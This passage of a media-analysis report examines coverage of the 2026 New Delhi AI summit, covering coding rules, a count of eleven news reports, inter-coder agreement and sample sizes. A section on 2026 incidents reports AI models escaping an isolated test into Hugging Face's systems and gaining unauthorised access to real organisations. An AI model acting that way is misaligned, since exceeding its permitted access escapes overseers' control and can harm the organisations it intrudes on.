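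According to the Carnegie Endowment, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar sees the network of safety institutes, the UN panel and the companies' willingness to test their models as real but incomplete achievements since the Bletchley summit. He also thinks people still do not take loss of control over AI seriously enough. One governance expert told Transformer that the main thing was to keep the summits going, because governments would be grateful to have one at which to respond if something bad happened in 2029.

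### Looking back after the incidents of 2026

The risks that Amodei and Hassabis had mentioned briefly in Delhi became major news within months. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of the sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In both companies' cases, autonomous systems had done things their designers never intended. Nobody had died, so Singh's "worst" had still not happened, but his reassurance looked less convincing.

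Hassabis's proposals became much stronger after the summit. In July he called for a watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It would answer to the American government, whereas in Delhi he had spoken of minimum standards that countries would agree on. By September Amodei wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Hassabis, who like him had stood on the stage in New Delhi seven months earlier, backed him.

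This would have been a good reason to ask what the summit had missed, but the later articles mostly criticized other things. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026) came close. Writing in The Pioneer, Mithun MK complained that the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, had treated safety as one item in a list of desirable outcomes when they met in New Delhi in September. He wanted India to argue for a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, with independent evaluators inside the AI companies. Safety researchers had made almost word for word the same criticism of the February summit.

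The summit returned to the headlines in June because of the photograph. Amodei said in an interview that his awkward moment with Altman happened because the event had been "extremely disorganised". A Congress official shared the clip, and the BJP responded by saying someone had edited out Amodei's remark that he meant nothing bad about India in particular, according to Outlook India. Ravindran, who had helped create the summit's safety record, gave the most direct reassessment of it in an interview that same month.

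Indian commentary on safety grew in the autumn, but it was about what India should do next. In September, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged India to use legislation to shape AI safety for emerging economies. *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported analysts' view that India is not yet pushing the frontier and has more immediate concerns in spreading the technology and managing the consequences. CNA illustrated the article with a Reuters photograph from the summit's opening day.

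## What systematic counts can show

A content analysis sorts a defined set of texts by written rules and counts the results. Searches for academic papers and media-monitoring reports found no content analysis that includes coverage of the New Delhi summit. One may still appear, since research on news often comes out long after the event. For now, claims about how "the media" covered the summit are based on examples and impressions.

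Commentators' impressions of the coverage conflict. In *Media can’t kill India’s colonial mindset if it bows before VIPs*, a column for the Indian media-criticism site Newslaundry, Sharma (2026) wrote that mainstream outlets "stuck to the expected script" and that it took social media to expose the robot dog. Six days earlier, Newslaundry's *TV Newsance 333* (2026) had said that television coverage of the same robot was glowing at first, then turned to confusion, outrage and "prime-time takedowns". ThePrint's readers' editor, Shailaja Bajpai (2026), defended the site by quoting its opinion editor, who said that the traffic, the crowds and the robot were "a tiny part" of its coverage. None of the three pieces gave a figure, although ThePrint could have tested the claim about its own coverage by counting its articles.

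### The nearest study

The closest available work is about AI news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East, including three Indian dailies: The Times of India, Hindustan Times and The Hindu. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024, a period that includes the Bletchley and Seoul summits but ends 17 months before the New Delhi summit. The study therefore provides no evidence about coverage of the 2026 summit, but its method is a useful model.

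1. Piper and Pearman searched a news database for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India.
2. They had a language model, GPT-4o, name the three central topics of each article, and kept the articles that had AI among the three. This was the best of four filters they tried on 100 articles that people had labelled by hand. It left 8,924.
3. They asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the moral of each story, a few keywords for that moral, and whether the story was positive, neutral or negative. They varied the wording of the prompts, because a model's answer can depend on it.
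4. They did the same with 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region, for comparison.

The fourth step changed the result. About 33 percent of North American articles on AI were negative, against 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. But about 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, against 15 to 25 percent in the other regions. Before adjustment for tone, the odds that an Indian article had a cautionary moral were roughly half the North American odds. After adjustment, they were only about a fifth lower. So if an Indian newspaper writes less about the dangers of AI than an American one, the reason may be that it writes less about danger on any subject.

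However, the prompts in the study's appendix are about how a story represents AI, which is an odd thing to assess in an article on Air India. If the models assessed the comparison articles this way, their answers may not be a good measure of how negative news coverage is in general.

The checks on the coding were also fairly lenient. Human raters found the keywords at least moderately relevant for 96 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 82 percent of Gemini's, but it is easier to accept a word like "responsibility" than to come up with it independently. The two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly. The list of cautionary keywords includes "trust", "privacy" and "fairness" as well as "safety", so the study cannot show how often anyone wrote about mass death or loss of control.

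### Eleven reports on the end of the summit

A small count can show how the same kind of work would go for New Delhi. The rule for choosing articles was:

- one English-language news report per outlet, on the summit's close or the declaration;
- a stored copy that includes the headline and the opening;
- the outlet's own report in preference to agency copy, and a report on the declaration in preference to one on something else;
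- a single outlet, with the fullest version, to represent everyone who printed the same agency text.

Eleven articles from a web search met the rule, seven of them from Indian outlets. The dated ones are from 20 to 23 February. Four are new to this report: News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the state broadcaster; IANS's *88 countries, international organisations endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), from an Indian news agency; a report in The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates; and Bloomberg's *Modi’s Chaotic AI Summit Showed India’s Clout and Constraints* (2026). Under the rule, the article counted for ThePrint is its own *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026), not the PTI agency story it also ran. The selection was not blind, because several of the eleven were already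 used as examples in the comparison of declaration coverage.

"Development" means access, inclusion, growth, public services or shared benefits. "Investment" means money or business deals. "Frontier safety" covers only measures against severe harm from the most capable models, and complaints that such measures are missing. "Catastrophic risk" covers only mentions of mass death, loss of human control or something comparable. The opening is the first three paragraphs, or as many of them as the stored copy has, plus any summary above them.

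| Report | Headline | Opening | Later text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDTV | Development | Development | Development |
| ThePrint | None | Development | Development |
| Deccan Chronicle | None | Development, investment | Incomplete |
| Outlook Business | None | Development, investment | Incomplete |
| The Free Press Journal | None | Development | Incomplete |
| News On AIR | None | Development | Incomplete |
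| IANS | None | Development | Incomplete |
| Nolan (Fortune) | Investment | Development | All four |
| The National | None | Development | Incomplete |
| Khaleej Times (AFP) | None | Development | Development, investment, catastrophic risk |
| Bloomberg | None | Investment | Incomplete |

Development appears in one headline and ten openings, and investment in one headline and three openings. Neither frontier safety nor catastrophic risk appears in any headline or opening. In the four complete texts, more on development appears further down in all four, investment in two, catastrophic risk in two and frontier safety in one. The mentions of catastrophic risk are brief: "loss of control" in Mark Brakel's complaint to Nolan, and "devastating new pathogens" in AFP's sentence about the declaration.

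Four cases were unclear, and the table leaves them out:

- Bloomberg opened with Modi's pitch that India could take a leading role in the AI boom. That could be development, or it could be national prestige.
- Nolan asked near the top who bears AI's risks, without naming any.
- AFP's opening has critics calling the declaration too generic to protect the public, but protection from what is not clear.
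- Further down, Stuart Russell told AFP he wanted binding law against "unacceptable risks". He had warned of human extinction that same week, but AFP's readers could not learn that from this article.

Counting all four would put development in every opening, and frontier safety and catastrophic risk in one opening each.

The rule also excluded the article that least fit the pattern, a piece in Time, because the stored copy has no headline. Near the top of the piece, the writer described the summits as originally a place for governments to respond to "threats from advanced AI". With Time included, one opening in twelve would have referred to severe risk, though only as history.

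Nobody coded the eleven reports a second time, so there is no figure for agreement between coders. A proper study would need one, and for a rare subject the simple percentage of matching codes is misleading. Suppose two coders each mark 5 percent of articles, at random, as mentioning catastrophic risk. They will still agree on 90.5 percent of the articles (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), almost always because both said no. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

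kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agreed on 93 percent of articles, kappa would be only about 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Counting the word or the danger

The result for safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. The next table applies three rules to the same eleven reports.

| Rule | Headlines (of 11) | Openings (of 11) | Anywhere in a complete text (of 4) |
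| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word "safe" or "safety" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Also "secure", "trusted" or "trustworthy" | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Only severe risk from advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A writer could use the second rule to say that more than half of the reports opened with safety, or the third to say that none did, without making an arithmetic error. Most of the six openings were counted because of official phrases such as "trusted, resilient and efficient AI".

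The first and third rules give different results only for the NDTV article. NDTV uses the word "safety" once, when it reports the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw saying that safety and trust were central to the discussions, and it mentions no severe risk. ThePrint summarised the declaration's section on secure and trusted AI at some length without using the word "safety", which is reasonable because governments had not used it there either.

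Much larger studies have the same difficulty. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software that recognises types of situation from the words that signal them. One type is the risky situation, which the software can recognise from words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", even in sentences that don't mention what is at risk. The study found that unspecific references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" had become more frequent after ChatGPT's release. The count of risk words can therefore rise without any increase in articles about catastrophe. For coverage of the New Delhi summit, a coder would have to record the harm that each passage names, with a separate category for passages that name none.

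### Reprints and cut texts

AFP's report is a single row in the table, but many newspapers printed it. Two more complete copies, in Dawn and the Emirati news outlet Aletihad, are easy to find, and both include the line about pathogens. If each copy counts as an article, catastrophic risk appears in four of six complete texts instead of two of four. Without AFP's text, it appears in one of three.

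Researchers studying what readers saw should count every copy, preferably weighted by audience. If they are studying what journalists decided, they should count the text once and examine the changes editors made, which can be large enough to alter the codes. Aletihad's version, from 4.53 p.m., mentions the pathogens and the $200 billion in investment that India expected, but no critics. By 7.33 p.m., Khaleej Times had a version that also included the critics. Dawn printed a shorter version the next day, without the investment.

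The choice between two articles from the same outlet affects the count just as much. Nolan's other report of 23 February, about the disorder at the venue, does not mention loss of control. If the rule had selected that report, only one in four complete texts would have mentioned catastrophic risk.

Incomplete copies of articles make the count understate mentions of severe risk more than mentions of development, because reporters who mention catastrophe tend to do so far down, while development is usually near the top. For example, the copy of AFP's report from the Malaysian newspaper The Star stops after two paragraphs, so a coder who took it for the whole article would record no severe risk. Seven of the eleven texts in the table are incomplete, so the count must keep "incomplete" separate from "none".

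A count of articles that open with development also overstates the number of independent editorial decisions when outlets copy the same press release. The government's release described a "broad-based global consensus on leveraging AI for economic growth and social good". News On AIR and IANS used those words without attribution, and Outlook Business changed a few of them. The National attributed the release's line about equitably shared benefits to the Indian government. Software that detects shared wording could group such articles, so that a study reports both the number of articles and the number of separate origins.

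### How many articles would be enough

Of the four complete reports, two international and two Indian, only the international ones mention catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence of a national difference, because if chance alone decided which two of the four mentioned it, both would be the international ones one time in six. The Indian reports also stayed closer to the official account of the declaration, which would explain the difference even if national attitudes played no part.

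Research on ordinary coverage suggests how many articles a count needs. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news about the risks of AI into categories and found that existential risks featured in 6.7 percent of the North American coverage and 9.0 percent of the European. At the lower rate, a random sample of eleven articles would include no mention of existential risk nearly half the time, and a researcher would need 44 articles for a 95 percent chance of at least one mention. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between those two regions, a researcher would need about 2,100 articles from each.

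These figures are for coverage that was already about AI's risks. General reports on a summit would probably mention existential risk less often, so the samples would have to be even larger. But a few hundred articles might be enough to detect a big change, such as a fall in the share of summit reports that mention it from 50% in 2023 to 5% in 2026.

### Indian languages and television

All eleven reports are in English, as were all the articles that Piper and Pearman studied. The search also returned no report on the declaration from such obvious English-language outlets as The Hindu, The Indian Express, Reuters, the Associated Press and The Guardian.

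Many Indians get their news from sources other than newspapers. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes news channels in Indian languages and individual creators with very large audiences, such as Raj Shamani, who has close to 17 million YouTube subscribers. The government has announced that its own broadcasters will collaborate with such creators. Official messages about the summit could therefore have reached people through videos that are not in newspaper databases.

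Including television in a count might change the results for the mishaps more than for catastrophic risk. The robot dog story began as a television report and, by Newslaundry's account, became a prime-time scandal, so a count of newspaper text would probably understate its coverage. It is unknown whether any Hindi channel spent an evening on loss of control. Nothing in the English reports suggests that one did, but they are a poor source on Hindi television.

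*Prime time international news on Indian television* (2026) systematically examined international news on the public broadcaster DD News and four private networks, including the Hindi-language Aaj Tak. A similar study could use recordings from the week of the summit. It would need new rules for the word "safety", because the Hindi word *suraksha* can mean either safety or security. The first two rows of the second table would largely merge as a result.

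### Separating editors from the agenda

Article counts alone cannot show whether it was the speakers or the journalists who left out catastrophic risk. Brookings described the New Delhi meeting as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", focused on spreading AI, so even journalists who reported it accurately would have written less about catastrophic risk than the press did at Bletchley.

One way to separate journalists' choices from the summit's agenda is to compare speeches with the reports on them. A researcher would take every speech with a transcript, mark the passages on severe risk, and count how many reports of each speech include them. Sam Altman's speech is an obvious place to start, because none of the three reports compared earlier included his warning about pathogens. Reporters leave out most of any speech, so the researcher would also have to mark passages of similar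 length on other subjects. If reports included 20 percent of the passages on growth and 5 percent of those on severe risk, the agenda could not explain the gap, though journalists might still have had good reasons for it.

To measure change since 2023, the researcher would follow the same outlets from Bletchley to New Delhi and code both summits' speeches and official texts by the same rules. Suppose, to use invented figures, that severe risk took up 40 percent of official speaking time at Bletchley and 4 percent in New Delhi. If a newspaper's share of summit articles on the subject fell from 50 percent to 5 percent, its coverage would have followed the agenda almost exactly, since both fell by nine tenths. If the share fell to 1 percent, its journalists cut the subject more than the organisers did. Articles from the same weeks on subjects other than AI, like those Piper and Pearman added,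 would show whether the newspaper's coverage had simply become more positive overall.

This method counts an article as faithful when it omits a topic that the speakers also omitted, so it doesn't capture that Nolan reported that loss of control was missing from the official outcome. A study would need a separate code for articles that point out such omissions.

Agency copy allows a smaller test that needs no transcripts, because every editor who used AFP's final report started from the same text. Dawn kept the passage on pathogens and cut the one on investment, the opposite of what we would expect if newspapers were dropping risks to make room for investment news. But Dawn is only one newspaper, and a Pakistani editor may have had little interest in advertising India's data centres.
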